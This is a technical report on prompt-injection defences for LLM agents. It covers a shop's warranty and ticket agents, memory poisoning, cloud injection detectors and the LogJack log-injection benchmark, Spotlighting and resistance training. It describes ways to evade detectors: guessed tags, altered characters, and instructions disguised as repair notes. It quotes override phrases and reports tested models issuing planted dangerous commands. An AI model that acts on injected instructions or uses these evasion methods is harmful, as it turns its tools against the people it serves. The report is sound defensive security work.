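The paper includes sample code that checks a serial number before it reaches the database. The code accepts the value only if it has exactly 12 characters and Python's `isalnum` function confirms that they are all letters or digits. It then inserts the value between quotation marks in a prewritten SQL query that looks up the status for that serial number. Inserting values directly into a query can allow SQL injection, but the check prevents it here because an attacker would need a quotation mark to break out of the quoted value and would normally need spaces or symbols to add a further condition. `isalnum` rejects all of these. The model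 also never writes any SQL, because the code supplies everything except the serial number.

A parameterised query would still be better, because it is safe whatever characters the value contains. A programmer might later relax the rule to allow hyphens in new serial numbers, or copy the function to search by surname and allow apostrophes for names like O'Brien. The pasted query would then be open to injection, and people could easily miss the risk because the query's own text would not have changed.

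`isalnum` also accepts letters from every alphabet, including a modifier letter that resembles an apostrophe. Some older databases convert that letter into a real apostrophe, but BigQuery keeps the two distinct, so the sample is safe in this respect. Chinese characters count as letters too, and 12 of them can form a complete instruction. A pattern that allows only A to Z and 0 to 9 would reject both the modifier letter and Chinese characters.

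That instruction would matter because the sample runs the check inside the function that the Data Vault Agent calls, so the agent's model has already read the Case Manager's message by the time the code inspects the serial number. The check protects the database but not the model. Kannan and colleagues describe this agent as accepting only a sanitised serial number, but for that to be true, the same check has to run on the incoming message before the model sees it. They also write that the Case Manager must not pass the customer's raw text to other models. A model given that instruction may not follow it, but code at the receiving end can enforce it.

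### Correct format and authority to ask

Another customer's serial number passes all these checks. It has 12 characters, all letters or digits, and it is in the database. An attacker could copy it from a photograph in a second-hand listing and type it into the form.

The sample query doesn't check who is asking. Kannan and colleagues note that their system doesn't use user delegation, in which an agent acts with the permissions of the person it serves. The Data Vault Agent uses its own identity, which can read everyone's warranty records, so the database's permissions don't block the query. The damage in this example is probably modest, because the replacement should go to the real owner's address in the company's records, and the agent may flag the mismatched details before an employee approves the shipment. In a system that returned medical or financial records, the same omission would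 be serious.

The fix is for code to look up the customer's identity from the login session and add it to the query as a second condition. The model must not supply that identity, because it may supply the wrong one after reading the attacker's text. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends something similar for tools, with the user's context passed alongside the agent's identity so that a policy can check each call.

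A correctly formatted value can also be mistaken for an authoritative one later in the chain. In the paper's sequence, the warranty status goes from the Data Vault Agent to the Case Manager and then to the Logistics Liaison. A hijacked Case Manager could replace "Expired" with "Covered". Both are allowed values, so checking the status against the list would not detect the change. Only a comparison with the original database result would. Kannan and colleagues mention callbacks, small functions that run before or after a tool call, to verify the data passed between two of these agents, but give no code for them.

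In the same sequence, the Data Vault Agent returns the customer's name and address to the Case Manager for forwarding, although according to the paper the Case Manager has no access to personal information. This gives personal data to the only agent that reads strangers' free text. Sending the address straight to the Logistics Liaison would avoid this.

### Memory and messages between agents

An injection that reaches an agent's memory can persist after the conversation ends. Unit 42 demonstrated this by using an indirect injection to alter the memory of a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites. Each user had a separate memory, which confined the damage to the targeted user but couldn't prevent it.

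AWS lists four ways for text to enter an agent's memory: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which a model merges or summarises old records. A team that validates only user messages leaves the other three unchecked. Consolidation is the easiest to forget because it runs in the background, without an outside user involved, and may use a ticket that arrived weeks ago.

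AWS recommends a sequence of checks before anything is stored. A schema rejects wrong types, missing fields and overlong strings. Bedrock Guardrails then scans what remains for signs of injection, and a further check tests whether the content fits the current task. The system rejects clearly harmful entries and quarantines doubtful ones for human review, recording the agent, session, time and source. The scan should run again before consolidation to catch anything missed earlier.

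The shop's schema could handle most of this validation. If the agent can store only an order number, an outcome from a fixed list and a date, a customer can't get it to save a note claiming that a manager has approved all future refunds. The agent could save that claim if it were allowed to write notes in its own words.

Microsoft treats an agent's memory as a control plane, a part of the system that steers the rest. It wants code to verify, before saving a note, that the caller may write to memory and that the user intended the write. It also says agents should avoid creating memories on their own from untrusted sources. These measures address whether a write is authorised, which a schema can't determine. Google's Memory Bank adds expiry dates, which at least limit how long a bad entry lasts.

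Messages between agents also need strict validation. The warranty system's serial number is a good model, because a single short field gives the sender little room to pass on an instruction. A prose message, such as a ticket summary from the shop's fraud-checking agent, is as hard to validate as the ticket itself.

### Taking only the fields a task needs

Developers can apply the same idea to what tools return. An agent that needs a colleague's email address may call a contacts tool and also receive the phone number, postal address and comments. Any of these fields could contain an injection. If the agent receives only the email address, injections in the other fields never enter its context.

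*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form of validation that uses two models. The first model reads the untrusted text but can't choose actions. It may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and items from a list the developer has vetted. A separate agent, which can act, sees only those values. In a shopping test, the first model scored each product review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product, and the agent received the median scores. For a calendar agent, the first model turned emails into a list of time slots. The design also caps the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

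Attack success fell to zero in those two tests and in a third with an agent that fixes software bugs. This follows almost directly from the design, since a number such as 7 can't contain an instruction. The number can still be wrong, because a reviewer can lie about a product or hijack the model that reads the review into giving a score of 0. Taking the median score limits the effect of one such review, provided there are enough others, but Jacob and colleagues leave misleading inputs outside the scope of their defence.

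This requires a developer to specify the fields in advance. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model specify them instead. Before each tool call, their ParseData module prompts the model to state what data the result should contain, in what format, and within what logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the module prompts the model to extract only those items, and the agent continues with the extract instead of the full result.

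Some tasks need a long passage, such as an email to summarise, and extraction may leave the injection in. In these cases, an additional module named CheckTool shows the tool's result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, CheckTool treats the text as suspicious and either rejects it or asks the model to delete the words that prompted the call.

The modules were tested on AgentDojo with three models and three fixed attack texts. The table shows results for the strongest of these. The tool filter, the last defence listed before the new modules, is an existing method in which a model selects the tools needed for the task in advance. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed without an attack.

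| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-70b | Qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% / 61.9% | 22.2% / 49.5% | 29.8% / 83.5% |
| Tool filter | 5.7% / 64.9% | 5.6% / 44.3% | 7.9% / 72.2% |
| ParseData | 4.5% / 54.6% | 1.7% / 38.1% | 2.0% / 63.9% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 0.5% / 48.5% | 0.0% / 28.9% | 0.1% / 45.4% |

Successful attacks fall sharply, but so does the amount of useful work completed. Qwen3-32b completed 81 of the 97 tasks without a defence and 44 with both modules. Yu and colleagues call this utility "competitive", which is generous. Much of the loss for that model came from CheckTool. They found that a model that reasons at length more often mistakes ordinary data for a trigger and deletes something the task needed. Giving the extracting model the whole conversation as context raised Qwen3-32b's utility with ParseData from 63.9% to 72.2% but cut Llama's from 38.1% to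 25.8%, so a team would have to test the setting on its own model.

CheckTool would also work badly for the shop. An honest ticket asking for a replacement should trigger a tool call, but CheckTool would treat the ticket as an attack. Li and colleagues pointed out that AgentDojo contains few cases like this, so the benchmark probably understates how much CheckTool would hurt an agent that has to act on what customers write.

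The method uses the terms of formats and constraints, but the same model writes the specification and applies it while reading the attacker's text, so the validation isn't deterministic. An injection aimed at the extraction step might succeed, and the three fixed attacks don't test for that. A team could get a more reliable result by having ordinary code check the extract, so that a date field can contain only a date.

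Even a perfect check of that sort would let a false value through. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to send a payment to Doctor John. The agent looks up the doctor's email address, but the record contains the attacker's. The address is in the right format and the agent calls only the tool the user wanted, so the money goes to the wrong person. Yu and colleagues concede that their defence doesn't cover this case, and that AgentDojo focuses on calls to unauthorised tools.

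The situation is common because people delegate so that they don't have to look up the details. Ma and colleagues call requests "param-open" when the user chooses the action but leaves the arguments to be read from outside content, such as paying the bill in a file. For these requests, the shop needs an independent record to check the arguments against, such as the bank details it verified when it first dealt with the supplier.

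### Fields that have to hold free text

A useful agent eventually needs a field that holds ordinary language. When the shop's agent replies to a customer, the email tool's schema can limit the body to 2,000 characters, but a paragraph containing another customer's address, or an instruction meant for whatever agent reads the email, can meet that limit just as a polite explanation of a delay can.

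Templates can reduce the problem. The agent could pick one of 20 standard replies, and code could fill in the order number and delivery date. That would cover many routine tickets but not unusual complaints, which are a large part of the reason to use a language model.

A list of forbidden phrases is the tempting alternative, and it fails in both directions. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous message, the parcel has arrived" is being helpful, and a filter that deletes the first half of that sentence removes the part the agent needed. Attackers, who can reword their text anyway, may even lose by using the familiar phrases. In Graves's tests, opening the hidden text with an order to ignore all previous instructions made two of the five models less likely to obey it. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 32.0% to 23.9% and GPT-5.2's from 11.8% to 6.1%, perhaps because their developers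 had trained them to resist that phrase. (Claude Sonnet 4 went the other way, from 43.7% to 59.6%.)

Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker that can write an injection as a fluent paragraph or as an entry formatted like the data around it. Neither form needs a phrase that a programmer would think to put on a blocklist. Any rule that blocked the passage in ticket 4127 would also block customers who quote what staff really told them. Telling an injection from a genuine quote requires interpreting the text, and at 10,000 tickets a day, a trained detector has to do it.

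## How well do the cloud providers' injection detectors work?

The detectors from AWS, Microsoft and Google block most attack prompts of the kind users type into a chat window. They do much worse on instructions written to look like ordinary business records. In a test with 32 attacks planted in cloud logs and similar records, Microsoft's detector flagged one and Google's flagged none. Tickets and logs are such records, so an organisation that relies on the results for typed prompts will overestimate its protection.

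A detector flags text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

### What each detector scans

Prompt Shields looks for user prompt attacks and document attacks, Microsoft's term for indirect injections. It can scan the user's input and tool responses for document attacks, but the customer has to select each of these scan points. For each check, it returns two true-or-false values, which show whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. The customer can set it to block attacks or only annotate them.

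Microsoft's list of document attacks includes fraud, so Prompt Shields is at least meant to catch the passage in ticket 4127. Microsoft suggests that customers who get too many false positives exempt trusted sources from the scan. Exempting the shop's own ticketing system would be a mistake, because customers write the tickets. Tool descriptions aren't among the scan points.

The prompt attack filter in Bedrock Guardrails has four strength settings, from none to high, and can either block a match or only report it. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines all the attacks it covers as user prompts. A developer's own instructions can resemble an attack, since both may tell the model what role to play. The developer therefore puts tags around the text that the filter should check. With two of Bedrock's calls for running a model, the filter does not detect prompt attacks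 unless these tags are present, so a team that turns the filter on but forgets the tags gets no protection from it.

The developer must also tag outside material as user input. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a repost of an AWS article, adds that the tags need a different suffix for each request. Otherwise an attacker who guessed the tag could close it early and put an instruction after it, where the filter wouldn't scan.

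Google's Model Armor screens prompts before they reach a Gemini model and responses before they reach the application. The customer chooses the lowest confidence level that counts as a match, for a whole project or for a single request. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes two gaps. The integration doesn't screen uploaded files such as PDFs, which the developer has to send to Model Armor separately. And if Model Armor is unreachable or has an error, the platform processes the request unscreened. This keeps the application running, but the shop would need an alert to know that some tickets had skipped the check. The command that sets up protection for a project starts it in a mode that inspects without blocking.

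| | Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Prompt attack filter (AWS) | Model Armor (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can scan | User input and tool responses | Model inputs, any text the developer submits and, since June 2026, gateway traffic | Gemini prompts and responses, and files the developer submits |
| What it returns | Detected or not, filtered or not | A verdict or a score from 0 to 1 | A block naming the filter, or a log entry |
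| What the customer can adjust | Scan points, and block or annotate | Strength or score threshold, and block or report | Confidence level, and block or inspect |
| What can go unscanned | Tool responses, if nobody selects them | Untagged text in some model calls | Files, and requests made while the service is down |

### Scanning tool calls and results

A filter on the model's input may not check what passes between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* uses ordinary code to add three checkpoints. The first checks the user's message before the model runs, the second checks a tool call's arguments before the tool runs, and the third checks the tool's result before the agent receives it. For the shop, the third checkpoint would scan tickets.

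The sample code for that third checkpoint labels the tool's result as output, which makes Guardrails apply its output policies. But according to documentation from the software company Redpanda, Bedrock's prompt attack detection evaluates only input. If so, a team that copied the code would scan tickets for hate speech and personal data but not for injections. Labelling the result as input should solve this. The team could check by planting a harmless test injection in a ticket to see whether Guardrails reports it.

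In June 2026 AWS made two changes that help here. The first is InvokeGuardrailChecks, an API announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The application sends it some text and names the checks to run, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each. It can check for injection separately from jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt. Developers write the code that acts on the scores, because the API never blocks anything itself. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that developers can call it before or after a model or tool runs, or anywhere else they want to evaluate text. That includes notes being saved to memory and messages between agents.

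A day later AWS connected Guardrails to the gateway that its agents' tool calls pass through. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can scan the input of every call to a tool, agent or model, and the output of every action it has allowed. Because these checks run outside the agent's code, a developer can't accidentally leave them out of one agent, and a hijacked model can't skip them.

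In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) describes testing the gateway checks in July. He tested the filter for violent content, not the one for prompt attacks, but both get their scores from the same service. The filter blocked a threat in Japanese only three of the four times he sent it. Jinno thinks its score varied around the threshold, so a text near the threshold may get through on a second attempt. Unlike Google's integration, the gateway refused requests when it couldn't evaluate a policy. If a policy required a check on the output, the gateway also refused every response that the agent streamed.

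These changes let a detector see more of an agent's text, but its verdicts are no more accurate than before.

### Thirty-two attacks in cloud logs

Outsiders can write to some cloud logs, for instance by triggering an error that the program records along with their input. Companies increasingly let agents read these logs to diagnose and fix problems. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) built a benchmark to test whether attackers could exploit this. Shah wrote 32 attacks and ten harmless controls and placed them in real AWS resources among realistic text. These 42 items appeared in application logs, error reports, software build output, account activity records and logs from small cloud functions.

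Some of the attacks contained obvious phrases such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others imitated the repair notes engineers write for one another, with invented reference numbers, or split a command across several lines. Their purpose was to widen an account's permissions, steal data, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code.

Each time an agent read one of these items, the test program also sent the text to the detectors and recorded the results. Prompt Shields flagged one of the 32 attacks, an obvious one, and Model Armor flagged none. An open-source detector from Protect AI also flagged one attack, and one of the harmless controls. Shah reports that the detectors caught the same attacks when he presented them without the log formatting, but he gives no counts for that comparison.

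Bedrock has no score because it didn't inspect tool results in his set-up. The paper's abstract still counts AWS among the providers whose guardrails largely failed, and the results don't support that. AWS's own sample code shows that developers can send it tool results, so nobody knows from this test how Bedrock would have done. (Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently of his job.)

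The detectors recorded their verdicts but didn't block anything, so the outcome depended only on the agents' models. Shah tested eight models and ran each attack five times, giving 160 trials per model. Agents could request any command, but the test program intercepted the commands instead of running them. In the main condition, the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. A second condition added an instruction not to execute any fixes. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the one the attacker had planted. The last two columns also count other dangerous commands, such as permission changes that the model generated itself.

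| Model | Planted command | Planted command, told not to execute fixes | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
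| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered more than the detector. Blocking everything Prompt Shields flagged would have removed one of the 32 attacks, while the rate at which agents issued the planted command ranged from 0% to 86.2% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command first, but it requested some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials and in none of the controls, so the injected text probably still influenced it. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret because it requested dangerous commands slightly more often in the controls than in the attacks.

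Telling the agent not to execute fixes almost entirely stopped seven of the eight models from issuing the planted command, but Llama 3.3 70B still issued it in 30% of trials. The instruction also takes away half the agent's job. If the operator only wants a report, read-only permissions would achieve the same result without depending on the model to obey.

A few of the models were better at spotting attacks than the cloud providers' detectors. Opus 4.6 noticed something suspicious in 80% of trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 72%. But noticing an attack didn't always stop a model from acting on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but then requested the rest of the command, which changed a setting in the production system.

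One person wrote all the study's attacks by hand, judged how well disguised they were, and sorted the commands with text patterns he hadn't validated. The agents were built for the test and could request any command, whereas a company's production agent may have narrower tools. There were also only 32 attacks. Even if they were a random sample of all log injections, a detector that caught none of them could still have a true detection rate of up to about 11%.

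Shah ran the models on 9 and 10 April 2026, so the results don't reflect AWS's June changes. He reported the problem to Microsoft and Google. Google replied that its vulnerability reward programme didn't cover safety guardrail bypasses, however serious.

### Why the detectors do better on typed prompts

*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, a 2025 test by the consultancy Wavestone, reports much better results for the same products. With their default settings, all three cloud detectors blocked between 95% and 97% of the attack prompts that Wavestone generated automatically with a tool called Promptfoo.

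In another part of the test, Wavestone gave the products a set of prompts, a third of which were malicious. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that were malicious. All three cloud products scored above 80%. Microsoft's never flagged a legitimate prompt, and AWS's was best at blocking malicious ones. At higher sensitivity settings, the AWS and Google filters caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate prompts.

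Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. Wavestone's attacks were mostly prompts sent directly to a chatbot to obtain harmful content or private data. A request for harmful content is suspicious whoever makes it, and the cloud products also have separate filters for such content. Jailbreaks also often use recognisable tricks, such as an invented persona without rules, and developers have collected many examples to train detectors on.

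The attacks in the logs asked for things that a debugging agent is supposed to do. Real repair notes tell the reader to run commands, and some of the harmless controls included such instructions as a record of finished work. Timestamps, service names and error messages make the planted command look normal to a classifier, an effect Shah calls "contextual camouflage". His comparison of the same attacks with and without log formatting supports this explanation. GPT-4o had a similar weakness. It resisted one of the obvious attacks in all five trials but followed one disguised as a repair note in all five.

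A detector that flagged every command in a log would also flag genuine repair notes, which differ from the attacks only in who wrote them. An honest employee might write in an internal note that a manager approved a refund, as ticket 4127 does, so that claim resembles the disguised attacks in the logs more than it resembles Wavestone's prompts. No published test on customer tickets shows how many such attacks these detectors would catch, so the shop would have to run its own test.

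The AWS guidance includes a tool for this, the Guardrails Optimizer, which adjusts a filter's thresholds until it does well on a set of labelled examples. AWS suggests repeating the process monthly or quarterly with samples of real traffic. The shop would need to include attacks written in the style of its own customers, because tuning on famous jailbreaks would only improve the filter against attacks it already detects well.

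Unit 42 provides some evidence for Bedrock, having attacked agents built on the platform and found that switching on the prompt attack filter stopped its attacks. But the researchers had demonstrated these attacks on agents without the filter, so they had no need to disguise them from it.

### Comparisons run by vendors

Companies that sell competing detectors have also published comparisons. Each of the two below favours the company's own product, which is a reason to doubt the rankings, but the results for AWS and Microsoft are still useful.

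*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors from AWS and Microsoft with DKnownAI Guard, which is made by the company the researchers work for. They took 1,018 prompts from public collections of attacks and had people decide which ones a detector should block. AWS caught 87.2% of the 852 harmful prompts, Microsoft 83.9% and DKnownAI Guard 96.5%. On the 166 prompts that people judged acceptable, AWS raised false alarms on about 10% and Microsoft on about 14%. Those prompts also came from the attack collections and were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates don't show how often the detectors would flag ordinary tickets. The test also counted a prompt as blocked if any filter caught it, including those for hate speech or violence, so the figures don't measure injection detection alone.

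*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by Enkrypt AI, suggests that a product's score can depend heavily on the test set. It reports F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. Microsoft's product scored 0.010 on one collection of harmful requests and 0.816 on a collection of prompt injections. AWS's scored between 0.785 and 0.994 on all five attack collections, but only 0.112 on a popular collection of harmless prompts, which means that it flagged most of them. This may be because many of those prompts tell a chatbot to play a role, and AWS gives a change of role as an example of a prompt attack.

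In the same paper's tests, Microsoft's product answered in about 0.07 seconds and AWS's in about 0.2. A large language model that reasoned about each text was among the best at catching attacks, but it took more than eight seconds per text. An agent that read 30 tool results in one task would spend at least four minutes waiting for it. This partly explains why the providers sell small, fast classifiers, even though Shah's Claude models noticed attacks that such classifiers missed.

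### Altered characters

Attackers can also change how a text is written without changing the instructions it contains. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors, including Prompt Shields but not Bedrock or Model Armor. Several of the researchers work at Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. The team used 12 methods to alter the characters in attack prompts. A language model can often still read the altered text, but a detector may fail to recognise it as an attack because it wasn't trained on similar text.

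Prompt Shields missed 72% of the altered injections on average. It had already missed 41% of them before they were altered, so the alterations account for only part of that failure. Kumar and colleagues gave Microsoft's product an F1 score of 0.816 on this same collection of injections. A detector can evidently get a respectable F1 score while missing many attacks if the set also contains many harmless prompts. Vijil's open-source detector had the largest drop in performance, missing 1% of the original injections and 88% of the altered ones. The second version of Protect AI's detector did best, missing about 20% of the altered injections.

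Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that altering a prompt may make it less effective against the model, and they call for this to be measured more carefully. They told the companies about the weaknesses before publishing, so the products may have improved since.

The Unicode cleaning described for the shop's tickets helps here if it runs first and both the detector and the model receive the cleaned text. If they receive different versions, an attacker can use the difference to hide an instruction. Cleaning can't undo alterations that use only ordinary letters and numbers. The researchers also got past detectors by replacing the words that most influenced the detectors' output, a simple case of optimising an attack against a particular defence.

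### A million tool results

Attacks may be even rarer than the five in 10,000 tickets assumed for the shop. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool results in a month and 100 of them contain injections. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. The 95% catch rate is generous for disguised attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
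|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless results | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. On a test set like Wavestone's, where a third of the prompts were malicious, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real, because attacks are much more common there. For half the alarms in the company's own traffic to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless result in 10,500.

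At 30 seconds per alarm, an employee would need 84 hours to review the month's alarms. The scanning is cheap by comparison. At the prices Wavestone reported, scanning a million results of 2,000 characters each would cost about $300 with AWS and $760 with Microsoft.

A larger share of this detector's alarms would be real where attacks are more common. If one message in 100 to a public chatbot were an attack, the share would be nearly half. Far fewer alarms would be real if the attackers disguised their instructions well. At the detection rate Prompt Shields reached on the log attacks, only about three of the 100 injections would raise an alarm.

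### Should a low score be enough to block?

AWS advises blocking even low-confidence matches because of how severe the damage could be. Automatic blocking saves the employee's 84 hours, but the agent loses 9,999 harmless results it may have needed. An agent that reads ten results to finish a task has almost a 10% chance of losing at least one, if the false alarms are independent.

Those figures are for the original threshold, which the company would have to lower to act on low-confidence matches. Suppose the detector then caught 98% of injections but flagged 5% of harmless results. The company would stop three more injections a month and block 39,996 more harmless results, or 13,332 for each extra injection stopped. About 40% of ten-result tasks would lose at least one harmless result. If employees reviewed the additional alarms instead, each extra injection they caught would take 111 hours.

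That is far too much for the shop to spend on preventing a £400 fraudulent refund. It could be worthwhile for an agent that can delete a company's databases, although removing that power would probably be cheaper. AWS rightly considers the possible damage in its advice but leaves out how rare attacks are and how much the filter's errors harm the agent's work. A team with 50,000 false positives a month would also have good reason to switch the filter off, which is the outcome AWS warns about.

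AWS's newer gateway doesn't follow the advice by default either. Jinno found that its default threshold for prompt attacks is 0.4. The scores move in fixed steps that begin with 0 and 0.2, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), another repost from AWS. A text that scores 0.2 would therefore pass. Jinno recommends running the policy first in a mode that only logs scores, then choosing a threshold from the false alarms and missed attacks at each level. This seems better than starting by blocking every weak match, but someone has to label enough real attacks, and a company may see very few.

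With the June scores, the shop could also respond to a weak match without discarding the text. It could block tickets with high scores and let the agent read those with low scores, while ordinary code sent any refund requested afterwards to an employee to check. If one flagged ticket in ten led to a refund, the 50,093 alarms at the lower threshold would require about 5,000 checks, or 42 hours of work instead of 417. Among honest customers with low-scoring tickets, those due refunds would wait a little longer for their money, and the rest would get a normal reply.

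## Can a model be made to ignore instructions in untrusted text?

Developers can make a model much less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but nobody has yet made one that always ignores them. The agent's operator can mark untrusted text and tell the model what the mark means, and the model's developer can train it to give such text less authority. Neither measure relies on a detector to identify attacks before the agent reads the text.

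### Marking the text

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method of marking untrusted text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, a system instruction explains the mark and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

| Version | What the model receives | What the system instruction explains |
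|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The mug arrived broken.>>` | The ticket is between the double brackets |
| Datamarking | `The^mug^arrived^broken.` | A caret replaces every space in the ticket |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG11ZyBhcnJpdmVkIGJyb2tlbi4=` | The ticket is in base64, and the model must decode it |

Delimiters show only where a ticket begins and ends, so in a long ticket they may be far from an injected passage. Datamarking puts a mark beside every word, including those in an injected passage. Encoding keeps the whole ticket from looking like ordinary language until the model decodes it.

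An attacker who knows the scheme may be able to defeat it. Fixed delimiters can be closed early by an attacker, like guessable tags in Bedrock's filter. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiting, although Microsoft's later article describes a version with random delimiters, which are harder to guess. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues recommend a new random marker for each call to the model. Five characters drawn from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possible markers. They also suggest inserting the marker at random points between tokens, because an attack written without spaces would otherwise receive no marks.

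The choice of encoding matters too. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could submit an instruction already in ROT13, and the defence would turn it into plain English. Applying Base64 encoding twice doesn't restore the original text.

The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. Hines and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4 from June 2023, on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt barely changed the success rate, and adding delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for answering questions, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%.

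When Microsoft announced Spotlighting as a product, it quoted the paper's main claim that the technique cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved that on both tasks, but Hines and colleagues advise against using encoding with that model because it decoded text so poorly that its performance on ordinary work suffered. GPT-4 handled encoded text much better, and with datamarking its attack success rate on the question task was 1.0%.

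The test also counted an attack as successful only if it took over the model's whole reply, so an agent that answered every ticket properly but also paid the attacker would presumably have counted as resisting it. Hines and colleagues report the same trends with a looser definition of success, but getting a keyword into a summary is still very different from getting an agent to issue an unauthorised refund.

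It is unclear why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues think it helps the model tell where each source begins and ends, but say they lack a clear explanation. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. They report that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, and that it would probably do badly against attacks in some languages.

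If Google's explanation is right, ticket 4127 is hard to defend against, because its claim about a manager needs no trigger phrase and stays readable with carets between the words. Telling the model never to obey the ticket may not help either, since a claim isn't an order. The shop would probably do better to tell the model what customers may request and which facts, such as a manager's approval, a customer's ticket can't establish.

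### Spotlighting on Azure

Azure offers Spotlighting as a preview feature of Prompt Shields, off by default. When a customer turns it on, the service encodes documents in base64. Microsoft says Spotlighting works only with models called through the Chat Completions API, one of several interfaces to models on Azure.

The feature is free, but it uses extra tokens, which cost money. Base64 turned the 23 characters of the mug sentence into 32, and the number of tokens usually grows by a larger proportion, because a common word is often a single token while a base64 string breaks into many fragments. Encoded long documents may exceed the model's input limit. References to base64 also occasionally appear in the model's replies, which would confuse a customer who had written in plain English.

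Microsoft's announcement, however, makes the product look like a detector. In its sample code, the developer submits a document and gets back a list of suspicious passages, each with a risk level. The sample leaves the text unchanged, so developers who start from it should check that their model receives encoded documents. If the shop wrote its own encoding step, it would also need to clean and scan each ticket before encoding it, because a detector may not recognise an instruction in base64.

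### Training for resistance

Spotlighting relies on the model to follow an explanation in its context. Training can instead teach the model which sources' instructions to follow. The model's maker ranks the developer's instructions above the user's request, and treats text in tool results as information with no authority of its own.

The maker then prepares many examples in which a tool result contradicts the instructions above it. One example might combine the shop's refund policy, a request to answer a ticket, and a ticket that demands a refund outside the policy. Training makes the model more likely to follow the policy and less likely to grant the refund. If the examples are varied enough, the model should also resist demands it was not trained on.

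The model recognises a passage's source from the chat template's markers, so the ranking works only if the runtime labels the text correctly. If the shop's program pastes a ticket into the user's turn, the ticket gets the same rank as the staff member's request. It is easy to make the same mistake with a summary from the fraud-checking agent.

Even an agent that ranks instructions correctly has to use judgement in some cases. It should usually act on an honest request for a new delivery address, because the request doesn't conflict with any policy. If a customer quotes a manager, the agent should give the quotation only the customer's authority.

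Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested two versions of Meta-SecAlign, which is Meta's Llama model with further training to resist injection, against the Llama models they were based on. Across 400 combinations of attack and task, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one. Because each pair shares the same starting model, the training probably explains the difference.

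### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from the card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's own measurements, including those for models from Meta and OpenAI. There is no note of whether additional safeguards, such as detectors, were on. A dash means the quoted results include no figure.

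| Model | Developer | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
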